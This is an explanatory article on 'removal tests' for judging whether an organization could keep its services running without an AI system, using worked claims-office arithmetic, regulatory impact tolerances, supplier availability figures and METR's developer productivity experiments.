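# Removal tests for AI: how to tell whether an organization can still work without an AI system

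## What does it mean for an organization to depend on an AI system?

An organization depends on an AI system when it cannot meet its obligations to others without that system. A counterfactual removal test, or removal test, is any method of finding out what happens to a piece of work when the system is removed. Analysts can reason this through on paper, or the organization can switch the system off temporarily and observe the effects. The term describes a family of methods from several fields, including bank regulation, experiments on software developers and economic history, and is not an established standard.

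Suppose two insurance offices, in Leeds and York, each receive 400 requests a day to approve urgent hospital treatment and must answer every patient by the evening. Both run every request through the same AI tool, which reads the medical file and drafts a decision, so a log of how often each office uses the tool would show no difference between them. Leeds has kept all its staff. On a day without the tool, they read the files themselves, stay two hours late and answer all 400 requests. York did not replace the people who left after the tool arrived, and its remaining staff can get through only 150 files by hand. On a day without the tool, 250 of York's patients don't get an answer by the evening.

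The difference matters for safety because an organization that finds its AI system faulty or dangerous can stop it only if someone is willing to accept the consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organization may keep the power to stop an AI system and still face strong pressure to keep it running. York's manager can switch the tool off at any moment, but doing so would mean serving 250 fewer patients a day.

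### Use, value, preference and dependence

An organization depends on a tool if its service fails when the tool is removed. Dependence is different from use (how often people turn to the tool), value (how much better or faster the work gets with it) and preference (how much staff dislike working without it). In Leeds, all three may be high, but the office still does not depend on the tool.

Companies mostly measure how much they use AI, because the software records it automatically. Barry (2026), in *If Your AI Tools Disappeared Tomorrow, Would Anyone Notice?*, describes firms that track paid seats, active users and tokens (the units of text suppliers use to meter a language model) but rarely what a process would look like without the tool. Such counts can overstate or understate a system's importance. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Amazon and Uber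 found that using more tokens did not increase output. Harmonic Security, a company that studies AI use at work, told Barry that nearly two-thirds of employees' activity on their personal AI accounts is for business, and the employer's own figures leave this out. A system that runs four times a year will also look negligible in any usage report, even if the firm can't produce its quarterly filing without it.

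How much people prefer to work with AI can also differ from how much it helps them, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found when it tried to repeat an experiment. METR pays experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decides for each task whether they may use AI. In the first round, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second round began that August and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first round took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, and that interval also included no effect.

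Meanwhile, developers' preference for working with AI had become obvious. More of them declined to take part because they did not want to work without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from the tools. If they were right, the tasks they held back were the ones AI speeds up most, and the measured gain is too low. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the percentages are out of date. The episode does show that people can strongly want to keep a tool while its measured value is still uncertain. It is only weak evidence about dependence, because the experiment did not test whether developers without AI would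 fail to deliver work they owed to others.

Dustin Engel, a consultant whom Barry interviewed, proposes testing for dependence by taking the tool away. If people can deliver the same work with a small inconvenience, he calls that usage. If throughput or quality drops measurably, or the firm has to move labour and time around, he calls the tool indispensable. This threshold is rather low. Without the tool, everyone at Leeds loses two hours of their evening, which is a fair measure of its value, but every patient still gets an answer. A test for dependence needs to set a minimum level of service, below which the organization fails the people it serves. Engel's distinction between employees and the organization is more useful. A tool can be indispensable to thousands of employees without changing the organization's turnaround times, quality or risk.

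### The service and its floor

The floor applies to the *service*, the output an organization owes to someone, such as claims decided or patients examined, and not to the tools that produce it. Financial regulators have developed this idea in the most detail. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers in the United Kingdom, requires firms to identify the services whose disruption could threaten the firm, its policyholders or the country's financial stability. Each service must have an identifiable user outside the firm, so payroll does not qualify on its own. However, the assessment does include internal steps that an outside service cannot proceed without. The regulator's example is a trade that needs clearance from the risk department. An AI system that gave such clearances would therefore belong in the assessment, even though no customer would see it.

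*Impact tolerance* is the longest or largest disruption to a service that the organization or its regulator will accept. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires a time limit, such as 24 hours or the end of the day, which firms may combine with a volume measure, such as a minimum percentage of normal capacity. Firms must assume that the disruption will occur, regardless of its cause or probability. The limit must also hold at the busiest times of the year.

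A limit on outages alone is too narrow for AI systems. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, gives the example of a credit-scoring model at a firm that has started serving a new group of customers. The model scores each application on time and the availability monitors show no problems, but the decisions get steadily worse. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how much error they will tolerate before they treat the service as having failed.

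A *fallback* is how the service continues when the AI system is gone: people, older software, another AI system, or a reduced service. Shelby's central claim is that a fallback that is documented but has no resources "is not a control". Human staff count as a fallback only if the firm employs enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise often enough to stay able. York may well have a written manual procedure, but it has enough people for only three-eighths of it.

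*Substitutability* is how quickly, cheaply and completely something else can do what the AI system does. Shelby sorts systems into three classes by substitutability. A system is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could drop back to a manual or rule-based process within its impact tolerance, and irreducible if no viable fallback exists.

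An AI system is *load-bearing* when its removal would push a service below its minimum acceptable level before any replacement could take over. Shelby uses the word more strictly, for irreducible systems only, but the definition should include timing. Suppose a bank needs three weeks to connect another supplier's model, but its customers can wait no longer than a day. If nothing else can keep the service running in the meantime, the present model is load-bearing even though a replacement exists.

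Dependence comes from how an organization uses the software, not from the software itself. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, wrote in October 2025 that how critical an AI service is depends heavily on the individual firm and changes over time with the firm's business, its volume of work and the available substitutes. York became dependent through a series of decisions about vacancies, and the tool may not have changed at all during that time.

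The Financial Stability Board surveyed its member authorities and found little evidence that they assess in depth how easily AI services could be replaced. Authorities that ask how critical these services are tend to rely on the firms' own judgement. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, British financial firms rated about 16% of their third-party AI applications as highly material. These ratings reflect what the firms believe, and a firm that has never tried working without an application may overestimate or underestimate how much it depends on it.

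### Four things an organization can remove

"Without AI" can mean several things, and the result of a removal test depends on which of them the tester has in mind.

The smallest removal is the loss of one model version, where the organization keeps its supplier and contract but uses a different model. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, customers whose workflows rely on an older model can use some of them for a limited transition period. For software that calls its models directly, OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in advance. On June 2, 2026, for example, it announced that one of its image models would stop on December 1. Customers did not get such warning when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025 and immediately removed several older models from ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported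 that this disrupted people's work and that OpenAI brought some of the models back after complaints.

An organization can also lose a supplier and all the models it provides. The most commonly proposed remedy is to make models interchangeable. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends converting every model's output into one common format, so that nothing downstream relies on the quirks of a single provider. It defines replaceability as the ability to swap one model for another or run in a reduced mode, without losing human authority or continuity of policy and audit. For a removal test, it is better to treat these two abilities separately, because swapping models protects an organization against the loss of a supplier but does not reduce its reliance on AI.

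A harder test removes every AI system of one kind, such as all large language models. The organization must then rely on people or older software, or reduce its service. A legal ban or a flaw shared by all such models could cause this kind of loss. So few companies supply the models that losing several of them would have nearly the same effect. The Financial Stability Board notes that building these models in-house is so expensive that financial firms often have to choose between using a supplier's model and having none.

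Finally, an organization can keep the system running but require approval before it acts. Amazon did something similar in March 2026 after a series of outages on its shopping site. It kept its AI tools, but junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for changes made with AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's view that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly and that AI-written code was not the root cause. Amazon had already made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a smaller interruption in December 2025, which it blamed on misconfigured access controls, not AI.

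This last removal, which brings back step-by-step approval, requires people to review the AI system's actions. Working without such approval is becoming the default in most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. An organization that is used to working without those prompts may not have enough reviewer time to bring them back.

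An organization can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Shelby's stylised examples could all describe a single financial firm. The firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions, but its contact centre has enough staff to handle the whole volume, so customer service could continue without any language models. It also monitors payments with a machine-learning model that replaced a set of fixed rules. The firm has since scrapped those rules, so it would have no way to monitor payments if it lost the model. The assistant shares a supplier with several internal tools and with the software that reads new customers' documents. None of these need be critical alone, but if the supplier fails, they all stop at once, and the contact centre may have to take the extra calls without some of the tools its staff normally use.

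An organization can also pass a harsher test and fail a milder one. Leeds can work without any AI, but it could still fail if the supplier replaced the model behind the tool with a version that misreads one type of medical file. Leeds has enough people to take over, but they would have no sign that they needed to, because the drafts would keep arriving on time and in the usual format.

### Hours, weeks and months

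The effect of removing an AI system depends on how long the removal lasts. In the first hours, an organization can use only what is already in place: the staff on shift, the software that is running, and any second supplier's model that has been connected and checked beforehand. A service with an end-of-day limit, such as the approval of urgent treatment, can meet it only if these are enough.

Over the following weeks people improvise. They work overtime, borrow colleagues from other departments, postpone whatever can wait and settle for rougher decisions. This can carry a service a long way, but backlogs grow in the meantime, and they can settle the outcome well before anyone misses a deadline. Suppose that York handled routine claims, with five working days to decide each one. It still receives 400 a day and can still decide 150 by hand. After three days 750 claims are waiting, which is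 five days' work. Most of the claims that arrive on the fourth day will be late unless help comes, although York will not miss its first deadline until the ninth. A replacement tool that starts work after one full week would still rescue every routine claim. For urgent treatment the same week means at least 1,250 late answers. The tool is load-bearing for one service and not for the other, with the same staff and the same replacement. (How to put a figure on the loss itself is a separate problem.)

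An organization can replace almost any AI system if it has months to hire and train people, rebuild the old software or redesign the service. A manager's assurance that "we could manage without it" is therefore of little use unless it includes how long that would take. The time needed depends on *retained capability*, meaning the staff, skills, records and procedures that let an organization do the work without the AI system. York's remaining assessors can teach new colleagues if they still know how to judge a file unaided, but if the last of them has left, York must first find someone who knows how the work was done.

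## How is the loss from removing an AI system measured?

The loss from removing an AI system is the gap between the service with the system and the service without it, added up over time. For a service that counts its output by the day:

loss = the sum, over the days in question, of (output with the AI system − output without it)

For example, a claims office might receive 1,000 cases a day. Its 50 staff can clear up to 1,100 a day with an AI tool that reads each file and drafts a decision. Without the tool, each person clears 8, so the office clears 400. If the tool fails for five working days, the office falls behind by 600 cases a day and ends the week with a backlog of 3,000. Once the tool is back, the office can clear only 100 more cases a day than it receives, so it needs another 30 working days to catch up.

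The measured loss depends heavily on which days are counted. Over the five days of the outage, the loss is 3,000 cases. Over all 35 days it is zero, because by then the office has decided 35,000 cases, as many as it would have without the outage. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021), a review of 273 publications on how infrastructure such as power grids, ports and hospitals recovers from disruption, describes the same problem. The longer the period an analyst averages over, the closer any system that recovers comes to a perfect score.

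For work that can wait, a better measure is the total delay in case-days, where one case-day is one case waiting for one working day. The backlogs at the end of each day of the outage (600, then 1,200, and so on up to 3,000) add up to 9,000 case-days, and the slow recovery adds another 43,500. More than four-fifths of the delay therefore comes in the weeks after the tool returns. For work that can't wait, such as approving urgent treatment, the backlog of 3,000 cases is the better measure, since a late answer may be useless.

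### The load-bearing criterion

Whether the office has failed the people it serves depends on its impact tolerance, which these totals don't reflect. Suppose that tolerance requires it to decide every case by the end of the second working day after the case arrives, and it always takes the oldest first. During the outage, it meets this deadline for three days. By the end of the fourth, it should have finished the 2,000 cases from the first two days, but it has finished only 1,600, so 400 are late. A day later 1,000 are late, and after the tool returns the office needs two working weeks to clear the last overdue case.

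The tool is load-bearing if the office breaches this tolerance before an adequate fallback takes effect. The 50 staff working by hand are only a partial fallback, because they slow the growth of the backlog but don't stop it. If the office can have another supplier's tool running by the morning of the fourth day, no case is late and the current tool is not load-bearing. If the switch takes one day longer, the current tool is load-bearing, because 1,000 people get a late answer before the office catches up.

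Poulin and Kane separate cumulative measures, such as the total backlog, from threshold measures, such as whether a service stayed above its floor. Only one publication they reviewed, a study of road traffic, compared measures directly, and its cumulative and threshold measures led to different recommendations. The claims office needs both kinds, the total to help judge how much a fallback is worth and the threshold to determine whether it must have one.

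### Why a productivity gain does not measure dependence

Each staff member can clear 22 cases a day with the tool and 8 by hand, a gain of 175%. Before adopting AI, the office employed 125 people, who cleared all 1,000 daily cases by hand. If the office had kept them all, each would still gain 175% from the tool, but a five-day outage would leave no backlog. The size of the backlog depends on how many cases arrive, how many people are working, and how many cases each person can clear by hand. The rate with AI affects only how fast the office catches up once the tool is back.

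A better tool can make the office more or less vulnerable, depending on how managers use it. Suppose an upgrade lets each person clear 26 cases a day. If the office keeps its 50 staff, it can clear 1,300 a day and recover from a five-day outage in 10 days instead of 30. If it cuts its staff to 40, which is still slightly more than the daily arrivals require, the same outage leaves a backlog of 3,400 cases that takes 85 days to clear. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* describes the general pattern, in which firms that hollow out their human staff "may preserve throughput while losing recovery capacity".

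Even a careful organization may lose much of its ability to catch errors without an AI system. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows this by simulating a firm whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The firm chooses how much practice and training to pay for, foresees the loss of skill, and bears the full cost of every missed error. With a weak checker, it catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With a strong checker, the rate falls from 99.3% to 21.5%, because skilled staff add so little while the checker works that the firm stops paying for routine practice.

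The percentages come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose, so they don't estimate the loss at any real firm. The gap also shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods, because the simulated firm starts retraining immediately. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means performance with a tool and performance without it can move in opposite directions. An organization that has measured only how well it works with AI therefore can't infer how well it would work without it.

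### How much is staffing and how much is skill?

In the example so far, the remaining staff work by hand as well as they ever did. If lack of practice means each can clear only 6 cases a day unaided, the 50 staff clear 300 a day, the five-day outage leaves 3,500 cases uncleared, and recovery takes 35 working days.

The old office, with 125 people clearing 8 cases each a day, would have had no backlog, so the whole 3,500 comes from changes in staffing and skill. How much is assigned to each depends on which change the analyst makes first. Reducing staff first assigns 3,000 to staffing and 500 to skill. If skill changes first, all 125 people stay but clear only 6 cases each, or 750 a day, and the outage leaves 1,250 cases. Removing 75 of them then adds 2,250.

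| Staff | Cases each clears unaided | Backlog after five days |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8 | 0 |
| 125 | 6 | 1,250 |
| 50 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 6 | 3,500 |

Lost skill accounts for 500 cases in one calculation and 1,250 in the other because the same drop in skill loses more cases when more people share it. Both calculations are correct, but a manager deciding what to repair should start from the last row, which describes the office as it is now. Restoring the skill of the 50 people who remain would recover 500 cases. Hiring 75 more people who work at the present rate would recover 2,250. Doing both would recover all 3,500.

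The 500 extra cases caused by lost skill can change the test's result, even though skill looks like the minor factor here. At 300 cases a day, the office has finished only 900 of the first day's 1,000 cases when they fall due at the end of the third day. It now misses the deadline a day earlier, so a replacement that starts on the morning of the fourth day, which would have been soon enough before, is too late. The tool has become load-bearing although neither the software nor the number of staff has changed. Total waiting also rises by a third, from 52,500 case-days to 70,000, because the backlog is larger and takes longer to clear.

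### Availability

How often an organization suffers such a loss depends partly on how reliable the AI system is. A service cannot be more reliable than a component it needs. A component that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a service needs two such components and they fail independently, it is available about 99.0% of the time and down for about 87 hours a year.

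Engineers at Google use this arithmetic to set downtime budgets. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a service that aims for 99.99% availability, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. If the service relies on five components with 99.999% availability each, their failures account for 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. Google's rule of thumb is that every critical component needs one more nine of availability than the service it supports.

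AI suppliers often fall well short of that. In late August, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% availability over 90 days for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. That is nearly 12 hours of downtime. Availability for the 90 days to late April was about 99.05%, or roughly 20 hours of downtime, which the Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) describes as substandard for business use. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026. For a later 90-day window, Notebookcheck reported 99.64% for ChatGPT, or nearly 8 hours of downtime.

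Even the best of these figures would use up all the downtime allowed for a service that promises 99.99% availability. The figures are also averages over many customers, and OpenAI warns that an individual customer's availability may differ. An organization that relies on a model should therefore keep its own record of outages.

An availability percentage also leaves out how long each interruption lasts. Two suppliers have the same availability if one fails the claims office on five widely spaced days in a year and the other fails it for five days in a row. If staff still clear 8 cases each, a one-day failure leaves the office with 600 cases to catch up on. It clears them in six days, with a total delay of 2,100 case-days and no late cases. Five such failures cause 10,500 case-days of delay, while the single five-day outage causes 52,500 and breaches the impact tolerance.

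Gan and Gan write that "average availability does not describe readiness." They kept their checker out of action 20% of the time but made the interruptions longer and rarer. A first unit of human skill became almost 80% more valuable during an interruption, but about 20% less valuable while the checker worked. A firm whose tool fails rarely but for long stretches therefore has the least reason to maintain skills while the tool is working, which is when it would have to maintain them.

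### Which organization should the test compare?

A removal test compares an organization that has its AI system with one that doesn't, and the one without it can be defined in several ways. It could be the claims office as it was before AI, with 125 practised staff and no backlog. It could also be the office as it would be today if it had never adopted AI. That office might have hired more people as claims grew, bought better conventional software, or lost customers to faster competitors. Nobody can observe it, so any figure for it depends on assumptions about the decisions it would have made over the years.

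Only the remaining option, comparing today's office with the same office without the AI, measures how much the office depends on the AI now. If the supplier fails tomorrow, the 75 people who left will still be gone. *AI Debris* (2026), which discusses what failed AI systems leave behind, states that the absence of a system "does not restore the human capacity it displaced". A comparison with the office before AI still helps explain how the loss arose, and a comparison with an imagined office that never adopted AI helps estimate what the adoption was worth.

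In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis added that one should normally hold the past fixed up to the moment of the imagined change, or just before it. Altering the earlier past to fit the change is called backtracking. A manager is backtracking if they argue, "Without the tool we would have kept our 125 staff, so we don't depend on it." To test dependence, the manager has to accept that the job cuts happened, imagine removing the tool, and work out what would follow.

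Estimating how the organization would have performed with the AI also takes care. Poulin and Kane found that many analysts compare a disrupted service with a fixed normal level, although demand varies and may respond to the disruption. Suppose a storm raises the office's intake to 1,100 cases a day, which its 50 staff can just keep up with when they have the tool. A five-day outage then leaves a backlog of 3,500 cases even if nobody has lost any skill, and the backlog does not shrink until the extra cases stop. A test based on the average day would have predicted a backlog of 3,000 cases and a recovery in six weeks.

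### Systems that cover for each other

Removing one component at a time can also mislead when another component would have taken its place, a problem that Lewis's theory faced from the start. For example, two assassins are ready to shoot a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The first assassin's shot caused the death, but the death does not depend on that shot, because the second assassin would have fired if the first had not.

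Suppose the claims office has a main AI tool and a standby tool that takes over within minutes if the main one fails. Either tool can support the full workload alone, and both send their requests to the same company's language model. The office's 50 staff can still clear 8 cases each by hand.

| What the office loses for five days | Cases it can clear a day | Backlog after five days |
|---|---|---|
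| Nothing | 1,100 | 0 |
| Main tool only | 1,100 | 0 |
| Standby tool only | 1,100 | 0 |
| Both tools | 400 | 3,000 |
| The model supplier they share | 400 | 3,000 |

Suppose an office uses two AI tools and can meet its deadlines with either one. Each tool looks optional when an analyst removes it alone, but the office would miss its deadlines if the manager cancelled both. If the manager cancelled only one, the other would become essential unless the office could replace it in time. The result of a removal test therefore holds only for the combination of systems in place on the day of the test.

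Removing AI systems one at a time can also overstate the total loss. Suppose one AI system turns scanned letters into text, another drafts decisions from that text, and neither is useful without the other. Removing either one reduces the office's output by 600 cases a day. An analyst who added the two results would predict a loss of 1,200 cases a day, twice the loss from removing both systems.

A standby also helps less when both tools depend on the same supplier. If two tools are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if their shared supplier is down 0.1% of the time, the office loses both for nearly nine hours a year. Treynor and colleagues similarly note that three copies of stored data, each available 99.9% of the time, would have a combined availability of 99.9999999% if their failures were unrelated, but that in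 practice failures are always related to some degree.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten AI systems have 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations. A more practical method is to list what the systems share, such as a model supplier, a cloud provider or the one employee who knows how to configure them, and then remove each shared item in turn. British financial regulators similarly ask firms that set an impact tolerance for one service to consider the failure of related services, such as those that draw on the same resources (Bank of England, *Operational resilience*, 2021).

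In a harder version of the puzzle, the backup acts without waiting for the first cause to fail. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. In 2000 Lewis suggested looking at the effect of altering a cause slightly instead of removing it. A small change to Suzy's throw would have slightly changed how the bottle broke, while a small change to Billy's would have made no difference.

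This idea also applies to an office where both tools draft every decision and staff use whichever draft arrives first. The office could work without the faster tool because staff would use the other tool's drafts. But while the faster tool is in use, changing its drafts would change the decisions, so any errors it makes reach customers. Removing a tool therefore shows whether the office depends on it, while making small changes to its output shows whether the office is exposed to its mistakes. Critics of Lewis's later theory objected that it counts too many things as causes, and it would similarly be a mistake to treat every tool that influences decisions as necessary. A tool that only rewords each letter influences every case, but the office could handle all of them without it.

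### Shelby's tiers and the fallback on paper

Shelby's AI Resilience Framework, a method for regulated firms, combines several of these ideas. A firm lists the AI components behind each important service and sorts them into four tiers. It then extends its impact tolerances to cover wrong answers, tests its fallbacks, and assesses each supplier across all the services that rely on it.

The tiers combine substitutability with criticality, which is how much a component contributes to an important service and how badly its failure would damage that service. Tier 1 contains critical systems with no viable fallback. Shelby calls this tier the danger zone and wants the firm to tell the board about every system in it, plan how to leave each supplier, and work on making each system replaceable. Tier 2 contains critical systems that the firm could replace or work without, provided it rehearses doing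 so. Tier 3 systems have no fallback but matter little, and the main danger is that the firm gradually comes to rely on them for something important. Tier 4 systems are unimportant and easy to replace, so ordinary monitoring is enough.

The claims office has a written procedure for deciding cases by hand, so it might put its tool in Tier 2. Shelby would want to see staff who can still follow that procedure. If a firm has scrapped its manual process or let it deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the system as irreducible, regardless of the firm's records. If this were true of the claims office, its tool would move to Tier 1.

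By the office's own numbers, "fictional" is a fair description of the written procedure in a week-long outage. Even if nobody did any work by hand, the office could get through a two-day outage without a late case, because the tool could just catch up within the two-day limit once it returned. With 50 staff clearing 8 cases each by hand, the office can get through three days, but at 6 cases each it can get through only two. The procedure therefore adds one day at best, and none once skills have slipped.

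The word is less accurate about the work the staff do complete. A five-day outage would leave 5,000 undecided cases without them and 3,000 or 3,500 with them. A fallback can therefore be useful but still too weak to keep the service within its tolerance. Recording how many days each fallback lasts would be more informative than recording that one exists. Shelby accepts that the tiers are a qualitative tool and suggests a numerical score for substitutability as future work.

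By the same arithmetic, the office must clear 600 cases a day by hand to get through five days with no late case. This fallback requires 75 people at 8 cases each, or 100 at 6, fewer than the 125 it once employed. Shelby warns that a firm can slide from Tier 2 towards Tier 1 without noticing, by cutting staff below the number its fallback requires. With skills intact, the claims office could still have survived a five-day outage after the first 50 departures, but the 51st left it one person short, probably without anyone noticing.

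Hiring or retraining people after the tool fails does not cover the immediate loss, because trainees cannot help until they are competent. Gan and Gan calculate the reserve of capability a firm needs if nobody replenishes it. If a firm loses 10% of its unaided capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the firm must cover the first four periods with its existing staff. By the fourth, it has 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of its original capability, so it must start with about 1.37 times what it needs. Practice during the outage or outside help would lower that figure.

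### When the system stays up but gets worse

Instead of failing completely, the claims tool could, like Shelby's credit-scoring model, get worse while still answering on time. Suppose its share of wrong decisions rises from 2% to 7% and staff don't catch the errors. The office still decides 1,000 cases a day with no backlog, so a measure that counts decided cases would show no loss, but 50 more of those decisions are wrong each day. After 60 working days, 3,000 more people will have received a wrong decision, as many as were waiting at the end of the five-day outage.

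Counting only correct decisions as output would fix the formula, but someone must find out which decisions are correct. Shelby suggests running the system regularly on cases with known answers. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors in otherwise verified cases, then scoring the staff without the tool, the staff with it, and the tool alone. Testers should count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a checker could avoid missing any errors by rejecting every case.

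Gan and Gan combine the two in a standard measure of how well someone can tell good cases from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good cases wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In one of the simulated firms, staff who wrongly flag 5% of sound cases catch 50% of faulty ones without the checker, a d′ of 1.645, and 91.1% with it, a d′ of 2.993. A drop in the checker's own score on fresh cases would show that it is failing even if it has never had an outage. But small tests can miss a gradual decline. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of this firm's unaided d′ is about 0.25.

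Once the office has found the fault, it may still be unsure whether to switch the tool off. Suppose that with the faulty tool, it makes 930 right decisions and 70 wrong ones a day. Without the tool, staff working by hand make 384 right decisions and 16 wrong ones, an error rate of 4%, and another 600 people wait. Which is worse depends on how much harm a wrong decision does compared with a late one. A single score would need a weight for each, and Poulin and Kane found that analysts often choose such weights without much justification, although the choice can change what they recommend. The office would do better to report late and wrong decisions separately and to decide, before any fault appears, how many wrong decisions it would accept to avoid a queue.

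## How can an organization run a removal test, and how can the test mislead?

The forecasts for the claims office depend on how many cases each person can clear by hand. The manager may believe the number is still 8, as it was before the tool arrived, when it has fallen to 6. An organization can look for such numbers in several ways, from drawing a map on paper to rehearsing a complete break with the supplier. The more disruptive methods usually reveal more about the service as a whole, but they cost more and put more patients or customers at risk. It makes sense to start with the least disruptive ones and fix the problems they reveal.

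### Maps and discussion exercises

To map dependencies, analysts trace every step of one service, from the incoming request to the answer, and write down which AI system, supplier and people each step needs. They can work from contracts, software logs and interviews without disturbing anyone, and a good map clearly shows when two tools share a supplier. But a map can include only the dependencies that somebody knows about or a log records.

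Google ran into this limit with a set of servers that its teams used for testing. Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, explain that these servers could be down for 48 hours before the support team had to think about fixing them. Everyone was supposed to know that real services should not use them. But experimental services that used them gradually became critical, and an outage of a few hours caused "widespread consternation".

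A map also can't show whether the people named on it would know what to do. A discussion exercise can partly test this. A facilitator tells the people who run a service that the AI tool stopped at nine that morning, then asks what each of them would do in the first hour, by the evening and on the third day. The exercise may reveal that two department heads plan to borrow the same ten people, or that nobody knows who can authorize a message to customers. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) warns about teams in which every difficult case goes to the same specialist. Such a team can look well coordinated as long as that person is available.

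Participants in a discussion can only guess how fast they would work without AI, and people are bad at guessing how much time it saves them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points on average. Transcripts of people working with AI don't solve the problem, because the tasks people choose to give an AI agent are not a fair sample of their work. METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate how much longer seven of its technical staff would have needed without a coding agent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long, and METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

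### Unaided work on a sample of cases

A parallel team does the work without AI while everyone else carries on as usual. The claims office could pick five of its 50 staff at random and give them copies of randomly chosen cases for two weeks, without the tool's drafts. Customers would still get the decision that the rest of the office made with the tool, so the unaided team's mistakes would harm nobody. If the five cleared 300 cases in ten working days, the manager would learn that each person now clears 6 cases a day without the tool, not 8. A senior assessor could also compare the two sets of decisions, ideally without knowing which team made which.

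This disrupts little work because the other 45 people can clear 990 cases a day with the tool. The office falls only 100 cases behind over the two weeks and catches up in a day. However, the five work in calmer conditions than they would in a real outage, when all 50 people would be handling an overloaded queue and asking the same few experts for advice. Liu and colleagues argue that a fallback has to work under real operating pressure, when time is short and "the person best able to help may be occupied elsewhere".

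The office can spread the unaided work across all its staff by picking AI-free cases at random, instead of setting up a separate team. Suppose its software marks 3% of the day's 1,000 cases each morning for staff to decide by hand. At 6 cases a day per person, those 30 cases take the equivalent of five people's time. The remaining time, equal to 45 people's, is enough to clear 990 cases with AI, so the office can just keep up with the other 970. Over several months, the manager can see whether unaided speed and accuracy are falling, and for whom. Liu and colleagues recommend periodic unaided tasks especially for less experienced workers, because the results can show whether AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill.

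The method gives a fair comparison only if the cases are picked at random and staff then do them. METR's second experiment on software developers had problems with both conditions.

### METR's failed comparison

The experiment described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) involved 57 developers, 10 from the first round and 47 new ones, who maintained 143 code repositories (archives of a project's files). They chose more than 800 tasks and described each one before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

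METR estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new developers 4% (with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more). It considers these estimates an unreliable guide to how AI affected developers' speed at the time, mainly because so many people declined to join or held back tasks.

One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks lowers the estimated saving from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each by hand or 4.5 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand or 2 hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment finds a saving of 10%.

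Refusals to join push the estimate in the same direction if the people who expect most from AI also gain most from it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds some support for this. AI sped up work by an estimated 6% across the whole sample, and by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before the random draw, would go much faster with AI. Developers' expectations therefore seem somewhat informative, although no reanalysis can recover the tasks they never submitted. METR thinks the bias has limits because only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out.

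The experiment had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining data would understate how long tasks take without AI. Some developers also produced work of different quality with and without AI, for instance with more or less documentation. And developers who let an AI agent run while they worked on something else found it hard to say how much time the first task had taken.

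Because METR had also cut the pay, it can't tell exactly how many refusals the better tools caused. The pay cut also shows why refusal is poor evidence of inability. A developer who would work without AI for $150 an hour but not for $50 still has the skill and wants more money for the inconvenience. Another participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which is a complaint about speed and comfort. To show that people can't do the work, a tester would have to give them a good reason to try and then see them fail.

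Unlike METR, an employer can draw cases from the incoming queue before anyone has seen them, so staff can't hold back the ones they would hate to do by hand. It should also count every case it assigns, including those that staff abandon, or the hardest ones will be missing from the results.

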